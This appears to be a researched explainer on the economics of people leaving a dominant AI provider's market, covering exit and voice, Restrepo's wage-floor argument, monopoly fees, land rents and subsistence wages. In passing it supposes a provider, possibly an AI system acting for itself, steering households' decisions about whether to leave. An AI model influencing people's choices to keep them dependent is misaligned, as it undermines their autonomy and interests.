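# Can People Leave a Dominant AI Provider's Market and Trade Among Themselves?

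## What it means to leave a provider's market

If one AI provider came to supply most of what an economy needs, people who disliked its terms might stop buying from it and produce for one another instead. Writers on the economics of AI disagree about how much this option would protect them. Some think it would keep living standards from falling below a certain level. Others think that people would often lack the land or freedom to do this, or that there would be too few of them.

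Suppose a thousand households in one valley can buy nearly everything they use from one provider, including food from automated farms, clothes, medical advice, transport and bookkeeping. They could also trade among themselves, since between them they own fields and workshops and include farmers, nurses, mechanics and teachers. The provider, which may be a company or an AI system acting for itself, is a *dominant provider* if most buyers cannot avoid its terms by turning to a rival. If the households produce for and trade with one another without buying from it, they form a *parallel human economy*, and their withdrawal from its market is an *exit*. *Autarky* is a stricter condition in which an economy trades with no one outside it, so the valley would reach it only if it also stopped trading with the next valley.

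The households' *fallback income* is what they could make for themselves after exit. Economists who study bargaining use a wider term, the *outside option*, for the best that a party can get if a deal falls through. The two are the same only when the households have nobody else to deal with. A rival AI supplier with decent terms would improve their outside option without changing their fallback income.

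### Three ways of leaving

The households could give up AI altogether and farm, diagnose illness and keep accounts with human labour and ordinary machines. The best-known economic argument for a floor under incomes concerns this kind of exit. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all economically valuable human work. Restrepo argues that workers as a group would not lose from AGI, and his argument depends on imagining some of them in a zone without it.

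People could also drop the provider and keep using AI, either by switching to a rival or by running an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's servers. How practical this is depends on who sells AI and computing capacity at the time. Where it is available, it is probably the least painful way to leave, but it doesn't help people whose only alternative is a bad AI or one from a company that itself depends on the provider.

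The households could also withdraw only in part. They would bake, build and teach for one another, sell some timber outside the valley, and use the proceeds to buy insulin and spare parts. But the insulin may come from a factory that runs on the provider's systems, in which case the households would still pay the provider indirectly. If they refused every such product, they might end up close to autarky without having chosen it.

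The same objection can rule out one kind of exit and barely affect another. Producing on a small scale is most inefficient in autarky without AI, and much less of a problem for a valley that still imports medicine. Shortages of land, energy and materials matter in every case, because even a locally run AI model needs electricity. Keeping members trading with each other is hardest under partial withdrawal, where they can still use the outside market. Laws, taxes and force can block all three kinds of exit. If households consult a provider's systems while deciding whether to leave, the provider could also influence their decision.

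### When the AI economy stops trading with people

The households might also end up trading among themselves without having left the provider's market. This is exclusion, in which the AI economy stops trading with people because they no longer offer anything it will pay for. *Can Homo Sapiens Sustain an Economy Parallel to AI's?*, a question on the online forum LessWrong, describes such a world. The advanced part does not need the "traditional" part, though it is not hostile and respects the traditional part's property. The post asks whether the traditional people could run a closed system of their own, and whether they would have to coordinate to avoid outside trade or would simply find local trade in their interest.

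Whether people can trade among themselves outside a provider's market depends on whether they chose to leave it or were excluded because they couldn't pay. Households that leave a provider that would still sell to them can see its cheap goods, and each has its own reason to go back. Excluded households can't buy those goods, so they need no discipline to keep trading locally. They also can't threaten the provider with a boycott, because it loses nothing when they stop buying.

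*Ascended Economy?* (2016), a blog essay, describes how an economy could do without people. Two companies, one producing steel and the other mining robots, sell only to each other and keep expanding although no person wants the output of either. The essay also gives a reason to doubt this would happen. The first companies had to sell to people, and the next ones sold to companies that sold to people, so every company should ultimately serve some human customer unless a closed loop forms by accident. But this argument is about how companies start, and a supplier that began by serving a human market can change its customers later. The essay also grants that one self-sustaining loop would be enough.

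Matthew Gray describes a less accidental route in *Vaniver's Shortform*, a collection of short notes he posts under the name Vaniver. He pictures an economy as a dense network of agents linked by trade. A group of agents with many links among them forms an economy within the larger one, as a company does within a country, though the boundaries between economies are partly arbitrary. Size has held the network together because, as Gray notes from Adam Smith, specialisation depends on the extent of the market. A lone islander has no use for a full-time farmer, a village of a hundred has a hundred people to feed, and a planet of ten billion can support huge investments that each make farming slightly more efficient. Everyone gains from belonging to the bigger network, so AI systems would have a reason to stay in it. They would have a further reason if some critical links ran between people, or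 if trade between people and AIs remained larger than trade among AIs.

Friction in trading with people, however, pushes the two economies apart. Two AI agents can agree on a purchase in a fraction of a second, while a deal with one of the valley's households involves explaining, waiting and checking. Gray argues that if AIs find it much easier to trade with each other, their economy can separate from the rest, much as the world economy has fragmented in the past when trade barriers rose. Smith's point then works against people, because every agent that moves its business to other agents enlarges the AI cluster, allowing finer specialisation and making the cluster a better place for the next agent to trade. This can happen without anyone deliberately shutting people out. Exclusion can also come in degrees, since Gray notes that the two economies could stay formally connected while everything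 of interest happened in the AI one.

By contrast, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, a paper mostly from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, expect the present path to lead to a vast economy of AI agents that nobody planned. They also expect it to be highly permeable, meaning that events inside and outside it strongly influence each other. They allow that some separation may arise by itself if people and AIs find it hard to transact, which is Gray's friction again, but they think complete separation would make an agent economy useless. This means useless to people, so the point matters while the agents work for human customers, but much less if the dominant provider is an AI system acting for itself. They add that permeability results from human choices but no single actor controls it, so one household or one valley cannot set it alone. Separation can also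 be useful, because a crash among fast-trading agents spreads less easily to a human economy that has few links with them.

Some early evidence suggests that AI agents will trade with each other unprompted. In the experiments in *AI Agent Economics* (2026), agents had limited resources and needed energy to keep operating. Without any economic instructions, they produced things of value, exchanged resources, gave each other temporary support and negotiated over access to opportunities. The experimenters had built the scarcity and the chances to produce into the environment. The result therefore makes economic links between AIs more plausible, but it is little evidence about whether agents that could also deal with people would stop dealing with them.

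### What comparative advantage guarantees

Many economists would doubt that exclusion could go very far, and their reason is comparative advantage, the theory that David Ricardo worked out in 1817 to explain why a country trades even with partners that are worse at making everything. What matters for trade is what each side gives up to make a good. Suppose that a household and one of the provider's machines can both make bread and cloth:

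| | Loaves per hour | Metres of cloth per hour | Cloth given up per loaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 2 | 1 | 0.5 m |
| Provider's machine | 100 | 200 | 2 m |

The machine is fifty times as productive as the household in bread and two hundred times as productive in cloth. In the time it takes to bake a loaf, the machine could weave two metres of cloth, while the household could weave only half a metre. The household therefore has the comparative advantage in bread, and both sides are better off if it trades each loaf to the machine for between half a metre and two metres of cloth.

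Suppose the household needs 90 loaves and 40 metres of cloth a week. Working alone, it spends 45 hours baking and 40 weaving, 85 in all. If a loaf trades for one metre, it can bake 130 loaves in 65 hours, keep 90 and swap the other 40 for its cloth, saving 20 hours. The machine weaves those 40 metres in 12 minutes and receives 40 loaves that would have taken it 24 minutes to bake.

The theory guarantees gains from trade, but they may not be enough to live on. Suppose the household can work no more than 60 hours a week. At one metre of cloth per loaf, it still cannot earn enough to live on. At two metres it could, because it would need only 55 hours. Comparative advantage determines the range of possible prices but not the price within that range, and a dominant provider has every reason to push it towards half a metre, where the household again needs 85 hours. The provider cannot go lower,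 because the household would then weave its own cloth. The household's own production therefore limits what the provider can charge, but in this example the household cannot survive at that limit.

The gains also have to outweigh the time and effort of arranging the trade. In the example, the machine saves 12 minutes a week by dealing with the household. If it were ten times as fast at both goods, the comparative advantages would stay the same, but the saving would shrink to 72 seconds. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a blog essay, raises this objection against the economics writer Noah Smith, who had argued that most people might keep well-paid jobs even if AI surpassed them at everything. The essay argues that for many jobs, an AI could finish the work in less time than a customer would need to explain it to a person. It adds that an AI may also do the work better, and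 that few patients would choose a human surgeon with a lower success rate.

Despite these objections, Smith can still appeal to scarcity. He expects some constraint, such as chip manufacturing, to limit the total number of AIs, so that all of them are busy with their most valuable work and leave the rest to people. A reader defending him under the essay argued that taking an AI away from fusion research to do a routine job would mean paying its owner for the lost research, and that hiring a person would be cheaper. This seems right as long as AI stays scarce relative to the valuable things it could do. If its builders can add capacity cheaply, the price of an AI's time falls and human wages fall with it.

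The table also assumes that the household has flour, an oven and somewhere to put it. If the household must buy these in the same market as the provider, and the provider gets more bread out of each sack of flour, the provider can outbid the household. Smith concedes a version of this for energy. The owners of AI might bid its price so high that people could no longer afford fuel or food, though he expects governments to step in before that happens. They may well do so, but as the essay observes, the argument then depends on politics. Who owns the flour matters just as much for exit, because a household that cannot get flour cannot bake for the provider or for its neighbours.

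### Leaving and complaining

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is the standard account of what the option to leave does for people. Customers or members who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it, which he called exit, or try to change it from within by complaining, organising or voting, which he called voice.

The option to leave can push a provider to offer better terms even if nobody uses it. Suppose a more fortunate valley's households could support themselves on 50 hours of work a week. A provider that wants their business has to offer terms that let them live on fewer hours, and if it does so in time, no household leaves. This works only if the households are able to leave, the provider knows they are, and it would lose something if they did. The last condition is the doubtful one. Twelve minutes of machine time a week for each of a thousand households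 comes to 200 hours, and a provider with millions of machines might not notice the loss. It still could not sell to them on terms worse than their own baking and weaving, but it would have little reason to offer anything better.

The threat of exit by itself secures people little more than the income they could fall back on, since the provider need only offer enough to keep them from leaving. To get a share of the gains above that level, they need voice, meaning some say in setting the terms. Voice takes time and effort, and an organisation that dislikes it can try to suppress it, as it can try to prevent exit.

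Hirschman worried that easy exit might weaken voice. The parents who care most about the quality of a public school are often the first to move their children to a private one, and they would have fought hardest to improve the school they left. A partial exit from a dominant provider could have the same effect. If the two hundred most skilled and determined households leave to trade among themselves, the eight hundred who still buy from the provider lose their best negotiators. A provider could also weaken the parallel human economy by offering good terms to the valley's nurses, electricians and organisers, drawing away the members it could least replace.

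Departures do not always weaken opposition among those who stay. In a 1993 essay, Hirschman looked back at East Germany, where the departure of critics to the West had weakened opposition at home. In 1989, however, the sight of thousands leaving through Hungary helped bring those who remained onto the streets. The Berlin Wall, which closed the easiest way out from August 1961 to November 1989, was a control barrier, an obstacle that lets someone else decide whether a group leaves. A cost barrier, such as the price of new tools or a year of poor harvests, makes leaving harder but still lets the group decide. The provider can then offer worse terms without losing the group. Behind a control barrier, the provider need not match the life people could have outside, however good that life would be.

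## The argument that people can always fall back on their own economy

Restrepo, a Yale economist who has sat on the economic advisory council of the AI company Anthropic since May 2025, gives a short proof that AGI cannot lower the average wage. But the proof relies on a model of how AGI affects production, and it applies only where that model's assumptions hold.

### What a worker is worth when computers can do everything

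All output in the model comes from different kinds of work, each of which people or computers can do. One unit of human labour completes one unit of work. A computer needs a certain amount of compute, written α, to complete the same unit, and α is high for work that is hard to copy. For any one kind of work:

work done = human labour + (compute used ÷ α)

Before AGI, α is infinite, so no amount of compute can replace a person. AGI arrives when α is finite for every kind of work. Restrepo also assumes that the supply of compute grows without limit.

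He then distinguishes bottleneck work, without which the economy cannot keep growing, from supplementary work, which can stay at its present level while everything else grows. Producing food and energy is probably bottleneck work, while crafts and hospitality are probably supplementary. Computers eventually take part in all bottleneck work. For example, if only people produced energy, its supply would stay roughly fixed while compute multiplied the supply of other things. Another unit of energy would then become so valuable that someone would use computers to produce it.

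From then on, a worker is worth the compute she saves. Suppose copying an hour of a nurse's work takes 50 units of compute, and each unit could produce goods worth $0.60 elsewhere. The nurse earns $30 an hour, because employers would use computers instead if her wage were higher and would compete to hire her if it were lower. Restrepo calls the 50 units the compute-equivalent of her skill. If she can do several kinds of work, the one that takes the most compute to copy sets her wage. People in supplementary work that nobody has automated earn less than the value of their compute-equivalent, because employers would automate the work if the wage were higher.

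The nurse's wage stays at $30 however much compute the economy adds, so labour's share of income shrinks. If all workers together are equivalent to 500 units and computers supply 1,000, labour receives a third of all income. Once computers supply a million units, it receives about 0.05 per cent, although nobody's pay has fallen. Restrepo cites estimates that put a human brain at no more than 10¹⁸ operations a second, so eight billion brains come to less than 10²⁸, while the computers that could exist in the long run might reach 10⁵⁴. Labour's share therefore falls towards zero, and nearly all income goes to the owners of compute. This is compatible with a floor under wages, because the floor concerns how much people can buy rather than their share of income.

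### The zone without AGI

The argument that AGI cannot push the average wage below its earlier level assumes a competitive economy, in which firms have already arranged production so that no change would increase total output. Suppose the average worker made 100 a day before AGI and the average wage with AGI is 90. Now move one per cent of the workforce, with the same mix of skills as the whole, to a zone without AGI, where people produce as they did before. They would again make an average of 100 each. The rest of the economy would lose their contribution, which under competition equals their pay, an average of 90 each. Total output would rise, which contradicts the assumption that no change could increase it. The average wage with AGI must therefore be at least 100.

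Nobody has to move to the separate economy, or even threaten to, for wages to match what people could earn there. Suppose people could make 100 a day by the old methods while employers paid 90. A firm could hire them at 95, use the old methods and keep the difference. Other firms would copy it and bid the wage up to 100. Competition among employers keeps the wage from falling below that level.

The 100 in this example, however, is the wage in an economy without computers, not today's wage, because the economy before AGI in Restrepo's proof uses no compute. Computers already do a good deal of today's work, so average wages could fall well below their present level without contradicting the proof, as long as they stayed above what people would earn with no computers. In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) conference volume, Thompson,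 Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) call the benefit to workers of going from partial to full automation "much less assured". They add that wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert part of a job.

The zone must also be as productive per person as the whole economy used to be. Restrepo gets this from constant returns to scale, the assumption that scaling every input up or down scales output by the same proportion. On that assumption, a thousand households could make as much medicine and machinery per person as an entire industrial country.

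The argument also assumes that people need only their own labour to produce things. Restrepo concedes that it fails if production requires other scarce resources, because the zone would have to compete for them with the AGI economy. Thompson and colleagues give rare earth minerals as an example. Restrepo replies that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it did not, he argues, the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise, and people own those resources just as they own their labour. But a household that rents its fields would not benefit from higher rents.

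### Machines, savings and the interest rate

Restrepo's zone contains no machines that somebody else might own, but an older argument that does include capital reaches a similar conclusion. Herbert Simon made it in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), which the economics blog Digitopoly revisited in a post about a more recent paper. Simon began with the horses that engines had replaced. He observed that the number of horses fell soon after the demand for them did, and that this need not happen to people.

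He imagined an economy with a single good that people can either consume or use as capital. If making one unit takes *a* units of labour and *b* units of capital, *w* is the wage and *r* the interest rate, then competition makes costs equal to the price of the good, which he set at 1:

*w* × *a* + (1 + *r*) × *b* = 1

In an example where the good is grain, growing a sack takes half a day's work and 0.4 sacks of seed, which costs 0.42 sacks with interest at 5 per cent. That leaves 0.58 sacks for half a day's work, a wage of 1.16 sacks a day. If a better method cuts the work to 0.4 days, the wage rises to 1.45 sacks. If it cuts the seed to 0.3 sacks instead, the wage rises to 1.37, even though the method saves only capital. As long as interest stays at 5 per cent, the suppliers of capital get no more for each sack they supply, and competition passes the whole gain to the workers.

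Simon saw one way workers could lose. Scattering seed instead of planting it by hand might take 0.6 sacks of seed and only 0.3 days of work. At 5 per cent interest the wage would be 1.23, still an improvement. But if farmers' extra demand for seed pushes interest to 10 per cent, the wage drops to 1.13, below where it started. Going back to planting by hand doesn't help, because at 10 per cent that method pays only 1.12. So a zone that used the old methods but borrowed at the new interest rate would not recover the old wage. Households that owned their seed outright would do better, since they'd earn the higher return themselves.

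Caselli and Manning (2017), in *Robot Arithmetic*, whose article appeared in a journal in 2019, arrived at a more general version without knowing of Simon's. In their simplest case, total wages are what remains of output after firms have paid for materials and capital:

total wages = output − materials − (interest + depreciation) × capital

Better technology raises output from the same inputs. If materials and capital receive no more per unit than before, workers must get the gain. With constant returns to scale, labour is the only input in fixed supply, so there is no scarce mineral whose owner could take the gain. Under competition, firms cannot keep the gain by raising their mark-ups over cost, and workers still benefit in the model if mark-ups exist but stay constant. A steady interest rate stops the gain from going to the owners of capital. Suppose an invention adds 50 to output in an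 economy with 1,000 of capital. If the interest rate rises by two percentage points, the owners of capital get 20 and workers get 30. If it rises by six points, the owners get 60 and workers lose 10.

Caselli and Manning saw no particular reason why new technology should raise interest rates. They note that in most standard models the rate depends on people's impatience and on how fast the economy grows, and they compared economies that had settled down and were not growing. Their argument is much less reassuring for AGI, because the economy in Restrepo's model grows as fast as its compute. In a comment under the Digitopoly post, the economist Ben Moll wrote that the result failed when he, Lukasz Rachel and Restrepo himself made the supply of capital less than perfectly elastic. If savers provide more capital only in return for a higher rate, a wave of automation raises the rate and part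 of the gain goes to people who already own wealth. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, raises the related possibility that AIs might multiply faster than factories and other physical capital. Equipment would then become the scarce input and wages would fall, although better technology could offset this for a while.

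The older theorem may not cover AGI. Caselli and Manning say that if robots became identical to people, labour would no longer be in fixed supply, and wages and prices would both fall to zero in their model. They call this total abundance and say that studying it would require a model of the transition. Their theorem is good evidence about ordinary automation, but the case for a floor after AGI depends mostly on Restrepo.

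### The average and the people below it

Average income can stay above a floor while many people's incomes fall far below it. For example, equal numbers of farmers, nurses and bookkeepers might each earn 100 before AGI. Afterwards, the farmers might earn 160, the nurses 110 and the bookkeepers 45. The average would have risen to 105, as the proof requires, but the bookkeepers would have lost more than half their income.

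The zone would not help the bookkeepers. A farmer, a nurse and a bookkeeper who left together could make 300 between them, as before. The farmer would want at least 160 to join and the nurse at least 110, which leaves at most 30 for the bookkeeper, who already earns 45 outside the zone. The same problem arises whenever the average wage with AGI exceeds the old one, because a representative group then produces less by leaving than its members earn by staying, so it cannot make all of them better off. The bookkeepers also can't leave alone and expect 100 each, because they'd have nobody to grow food or treat the sick. In a perfectly competitive economy, the people who lose from AGI may therefore have a fallback income far below what they used to earn.

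Caselli and Manning show that at least one type of worker must gain, and that the average real wage rises if machines and other investment goods do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods. They acknowledge that the majority of workers might still lose, and that some might find no employer even at a wage of zero. If people could move freely between occupations, pay differences would stay constant and everyone would gain. Such movement may be realistic for young people choosing a career, but it is less so for a fifty-year-old bookkeeper. A government could also tax the winners' wages to compensate the losers, which Caselli and Manning consider economically simple but possibly difficult politically.

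In Restrepo's model, how suddenly people lose out depends on what limits automation. When compute is scarce, firms automate work gradually, and people have time to move to other tasks. If compute is plentiful and the limit is better algorithms, firms adopt each breakthrough at once. A group of workers then sees its wage drop immediately when firms automate the last task it can do, because until then those workers were the only source of something everyone needed.

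### What a monopolist can charge

All these results assume competition. If one provider sets the price, its customers' income depends much more directly on what they could make alone. Thompson and colleagues add that the owners of AI might become rich enough to dominate politics, and that workers might then no longer receive the value of what they contribute.

If a household makes 20 a year by itself and 100 with the provider's AI, the provider can charge up to 80 a year, because at any higher fee the household would do better alone. Leaving may also cost money, such as for buying tools. If it costs 5 a year, the household would have only 15 after leaving, and the provider can charge up to 85. If the household has also lost skills while relying on the AI, it might make only 12 by itself, which leaves 7 after the cost of leaving and raises the highest fee to 93.

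| | Income with AI | Fallback income | Cost of leaving | Highest fee | Left for the household |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household can leave freely | 100 | 20 | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| Leaving costs 5 | 100 | 20 | 5 | 85 | 15 |
| Household has also lost skills | 100 | 12 | 5 | 93 | 7 |

Being able to leave still protects the household in all three cases, but it guarantees at most 20 out of 100. The provider can also profit from weakening that protection. It can spend money to make leaving harder, or to discourage people from practising old skills, and recover the money through the fee.

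These are the highest fees the provider could charge a single household whose circumstances it knows. If it must charge everyone the same fee, households with good alternatives can protect the others. Suppose 700 of the valley's thousand households could make 60 alone, the other 300 could make 20, and leaving is free. At a fee of 80, only the 300 would stay, and the provider would collect 24,000. At a fee of 40, everyone would stay, and it would collect 40,000. The provider would therefore choose 40, leaving even the 300 with 60 each. That protection ends if the provider can charge each household a different fee, or if the 700 leave for good.

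In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, an NBER chapter, Athey and Scott Morton (2025) study a foreign monopolist that sells AI to a country's firms. It can charge each firm both a fixed access fee and a usage fee. Firms that adopt the AI stop employing unskilled workers. These workers move into the rest of the economy, where each additional worker adds less output than the one before, so their wages fall. The monopolist typically raises its fees until firms are just willing to adopt, as in the household case. If one fee is capped, it raises the other.

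In this model, cheap AI generally makes the country as a whole richer, although unskilled workers tend to lose. Expensive AI can leave the country poorer than it was without AI. High usage fees keep prices from falling much, access fees reduce the number of firms and so the variety of goods, and the fees go abroad instead of becoming income at home. Athey and Scott Morton suggest that the model may also approximate a country whose own AI companies earn large profits that do not circulate widely. The model fits the valley in either case, because the provider's profits would go to people who live elsewhere.

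### How sensible purchases can make a community poorer

Athey and Scott Morton argue that firms would buy AI even when it makes their country poorer, because each firm considers its own costs when it decides. It ignores how its decision affects other people's wages and whether its payments stay in the country.

A workshop in the valley might pay 100 a week in wages when the provider offers to do the same work for 95. The owner saves 5 by accepting. If the dismissed workers can earn only 60 elsewhere, the valley's income falls by 35 a week, because it loses 100 in wages and gets back 60 from the new jobs and 5 from the owner's savings. Every workshop owner could face the same choice and also accept.

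An economist would object that workers whose next best job paid 60 should have accepted less than 100. At a wage of 60, the provider would have to charge slightly less than 60 to keep the workshop's business. The workers would lose about 40 a week, but the owner or the customers would gain slightly more than that, so the valley as a whole would come out slightly ahead. Athey and Scott Morton include this effect. As more firms adopt AI, displaced workers become cheaper to hire, and the monopolist must keep its fees lower to keep its customers. But the country may still lose because income falls and firms disappear.

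Lower wages also mean poorer customers. *The AI Layoff Trap*, a paper from March 2026, studies what happens when a firm keeps the whole saving from automating a job while the loss of the worker's spending is spread across many firms. Suppose the valley has five workshops, the wage is 100 and AI does the job for 60. Each dismissal saves the owner 40. If it also cuts the workshops' combined earnings by 80, spread evenly, the owner loses only 16 and still gains overall, but the five workshops together lose 80 to save 40. *The AI Layoff Trap* finds that falling wages weaken this incentive without removing the problem. At a wage of 75, with the lost earnings falling in proportion to 60, an owner would still save 15 and lose 12. Dismissals would stop being profitable only when the wage fell to about 71, or to about 61 if there were fifty workshops, which is barely above the cost of the AI.

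Once most firms have automated, going back can be difficult even if everyone would prefer it. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) describes an economy with two stable states, one in which firms automate and another in which they employ people and use AI to assist them. When employment is high, people spend enough that a firm can cover the cost of keeping its team, but when employment is low, the local market is too small for any single firm to recover the cost of rebuilding one. For example, a team that brings in a tenth of local spending might earn 70 and cost 60 in a valley where most people have jobs, but earn 40 and cost 50 in a valley where few do. Wages are lower in the poorer valley, but spending has fallen by more, so no owner will be the first to hire.

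The valley could escape if all its workshops hired at once, and a parallel human economy would be one way to arrange that. Households that commit to buying from each other create the customers that no workshop could create alone. This seems to be the best economic reason for households to leave together, even when each one gains on its own from buying the provider's AI. It also means that a household's fallback income depends on how many others would leave with it.

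### A price that depends on wages

The price a provider can charge employers is also limited by their option to hire people instead. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, analyse this limit in an economy that produces its own AI. One group of workers does tasks that AI can also do, and another has the skills to build AI. As long as employers use both AI and people for the same tasks, the price of AI equals the wage of the workers it can replace. If AI were cheaper, employers would switch to it until the wage had fallen to match.

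A monopolist therefore has to consider how its sales affect that wage. Selling AI equivalent to 100 workers might lower the wage, and with it the price of AI, to 50. Selling the equivalent of 200 might lower both to 20. The monopolist would earn 5,000 from the smaller quantity and 4,000 from the larger, before costs. So Jackson and Kanik's monopolist sells less AI than competing providers would, which slows adoption. It can also gain by employing more of the replaceable workers itself, because this makes them scarcer for other employers and raises what those employers will pay for AI.

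Under monopoly, the wages of workers whom AI can replace still fall, but by less than under competition. The people who build AI earn less than they would under competition, and the economy produces less. Jackson and Kanik argue that all workers could do better under competition if the government redistributed the gains, because there would be more to share. Taxing the monopolist's profits would not raise enough at first to cover the replaceable workers' losses. In one of their simulations, the profits could cover those losses only after AI had become about 5.9 times as productive as it was when firms first adopted it.

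In Athey and Scott Morton's model, by contrast, a higher AI price usually lowers the real wages of displaced workers. The two models disagree mainly because they describe adoption differently. In Jackson and Kanik's model, employers replace people gradually, so a higher price saves some jobs. In Athey and Scott Morton's, firms either adopt AI and drop all unskilled labour or don't adopt it, so a slightly higher fee makes the adopters' goods more expensive without bringing any of those jobs back. Jackson and Kanik's model probably fits the valley better if its workshops could automate one task at a time.

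Neither model lets workers withdraw from the market. If the valley's households could live off their own fields and workshops, an employer could hire them only by paying at least what they could make there.

### What a real group would need

Restrepo's proof puts a representative group into the zone by assumption. An actual group would have to get there and then live on what it made, which requires five things that the proof either assumes or has no need for:

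- access to resources, meaning that the group owns land, energy, materials and tools or can afford them while the AI economy is bidding for the same things;
- sufficient size, since a small group may be unable to make at any reasonable cost what a large economy makes cheaply;
- cohesion, so that members keep trading with one another even when some of them, like the farmer who could earn 160 outside, would do better by going back;
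- freedom to leave, without a government or the provider forbidding the exit or seizing what the group produces;
- the capacity to decide, which includes knowing what life outside would be like and being able to judge it without the provider steering the answer.

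## Land, energy and materials for a separate economy

In Restrepo's proof, the people who enter the zone without AGI need only their own labour. The valley's households also need fields, and if they don't own any, they must match what the dominant provider's customers would pay. Land is a *fixed factor*, an input whose supply cannot expand to meet demand. When production needs a fixed factor, AGI can push wages below their pre-AGI level even in a perfectly competitive economy.

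### How AI labour lowers wages and raises rents

Suppose the valley has a thousand households and a thousand plots of land, and each household makes 20 a year on one plot. Economists often describe production with a Cobb-Douglas function, which raises each input to a fixed power and multiplies the results:

output = 20 × labour⁰·⁸ × land⁰·²

The powers add up to 1, so doubling both labour and land would double output, but nobody can double the land. Under competition, workers earn what one more worker would add to output, and a plot earns what one more plot would add. Differentiating the function with respect to each input gives:

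wage = 16 × (land ÷ labour)⁰·²

rent per plot = 4 × (labour ÷ land)⁰·⁸

With a thousand households and a thousand plots, the wage is 16 and the rent is 4, which add up to the 20. Suppose AI systems arrive that can do all the households' work, so that AI labour adds to human labour in the formula.

| Total labour, compared with the households alone | Wage | Rent per plot | Income of a household that works and owns one plot |
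|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 16.0 | 4.0 | 20.0 |
| 2 times | 13.9 | 7.0 | 20.9 |
| 10 times | 10.1 | 25.2 | 35.3 |
| 100 times | 6.4 | 159.2 | 165.6 |

The wage falls because each worker, human or AI, has less land to work with. Rent rises because more workers compete for each plot. At every step, a household that owns an average plot gains and one that lives on wages loses.

Restrepo's argument still holds if people take land with them. If ten households move to the zone with ten plots, they make 20 each, as they did before AGI. The rest of the economy loses their wages and the rent of their plots. By the same reasoning as before, a household's wage and rent together cannot be less than 20, but its wage alone can be. Restrepo is therefore right about combined income, but this is reassuring only for people who own a fair share of the resources.

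His result for wages would hold, Thompson and colleagues note, only if AI replaced materials, space and energy as well as labour. AI might do some of this. If it found a cheap way to grow food in stacked trays under lamps, the valley would need fewer fields but more electricity, so relieving one shortage could worsen another.

### The chance that wages fall below subsistence

Matthew Barnett made a similar argument in the essay Epoch AI published in January 2025. His version also includes capital, such as factories and roads, which AI could multiply along with labour. Land would still limit output, so wages would fall as labour and capital grew together.

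Better technology could offset the fall in wages. In the valley, a tenfold increase in labour cuts the wage by 37 per cent, so productivity would have to rise by 58 per cent to restore it. If total labour doubled every three years, productivity would have to grow by nearly 5 per cent a year to keep the wage steady. That would be very fast by past standards, but it may be possible if AI also does the research. Barnett thinks innovation could keep wages up for many years after companies deploy AGI widely.

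He doubts that innovation could keep wages up forever. If productivity grew by only 1 per cent a year, it would multiply by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, more AI labour would lower wages again.

Before the Industrial Revolution, when wages fell below subsistence, people died of hunger, labour became scarcer and wages recovered. AGI would remove this floor on wages, because AI systems could replace the missing workers. Wages could then fall to the cost of running an AI that does the same work, which may be well below what a person needs to stay alive.

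In Epoch AI's essay, Barnett guesses that the chance of wages falling below subsistence is roughly 1 in 3 before 2045 and 2 in 3 before 2125. These guesses, which are not results of the model, allow for laws that protect human workers, customers who prefer people, and a period in which few would trust AI to manage or govern.

The earlier date depends heavily on how fast AI labour can grow. Thompson and colleagues warn that computing may not keep getting cheaper as it used to. The performance per dollar of ordinary microprocessors improved 48 per cent a year in 1994–2004 but only 8 per cent a year in 2008–2013, although the chips that run AI have kept improving for longer. Slower growth in computing would give technology more time to raise wages, but land would still set a limit in the long run.

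Barnett is nevertheless optimistic about human welfare, as distinct from wages. He thinks people could live comfortably on investments, government payments and charity, though he does not rule out their losing their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution. Households that leave the provider's market have less reason for optimism, because their outside income may stop and they can count only on what they produce with their own labour and property.

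### Whether AI replaces people perfectly

The argument counts AI as additional labour. One objection is that AI is better understood as capital, and in Barnett's formula more capital raises wages. This is convincing as long as AI needs people to direct or finish its work. Power looms replaced weavers, yet wages rose over the industrial age, partly because the new machines needed operators and cheaper goods found many more buyers. But automatic telephone exchanges did not need operators, and AGI could also direct its own work, in which case calling it capital would not make an additional person more useful.

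In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) accepts that AI can be modelled as labour but denies that it is a perfect substitute for people. Perfect substitutes can replace each other at the same rate in every task, so an AI that could replace ten software engineers would also have to be able to replace ten mechanics or ten piano teachers. Even people are not perfect substitutes for each other. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily employers can replace one input with another, and it is infinite for perfect substitutes. Tabarrok cites estimates of just under 2 between workers with more and less education.

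If an AI is a thousand times as good as a person at software but only twice as good at economics, people can do economics and leave the AIs free to write software. Engines, by contrast, were better than horses by about the same factor at everything horses did. People can also use new machines, which horses couldn't, and they tend to spend their extra income on things other people make.

Tabarrok concedes that this does not guarantee higher wages, since the prices of what people make could fall faster than their output rises. He also accepts that in Barnett's model, decreasing returns could leave wages lower, for instance because factories had already taken all the best sites. He would be more worried if AI's intelligence stagnated while robotics advanced quickly, because robots might then replace many workers without bringing much new technology or wealth.

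*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) gives Tabarrok's view some support. In its model, AI lowers wages only if it replaces labour more easily than any existing estimate suggests. Below that threshold, wages rise, though output rises faster and labour's share of income can still fall. But those estimates come from economies in which machines still needed people, and in the same model wages fall if AI is a perfect substitute for labour.

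AI could approach that condition gradually. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), labour income near full automation depends on the product of two quantities. The first reflects how much work still requires people and how much technology improves their performance in it, and the second reflects the productivity of the surrounding economy. If the first halves while the second doubles, labour income stays the same. Whether the work that still requires people protects wages therefore depends on how fast it disappears relative to the growth in the economy's productivity.

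Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, considers what happens to wages once machines can produce everything without people. Even then, machines may be imperfect substitutes for workers, so that adding machines still makes a worker somewhat more productive. The effect on wages depends on this and on returns to scale in labour and capital together. Trammell assumes that machines are plentiful, that wages roughly follow what workers add to output, and that no separate advance makes human labour more productive.

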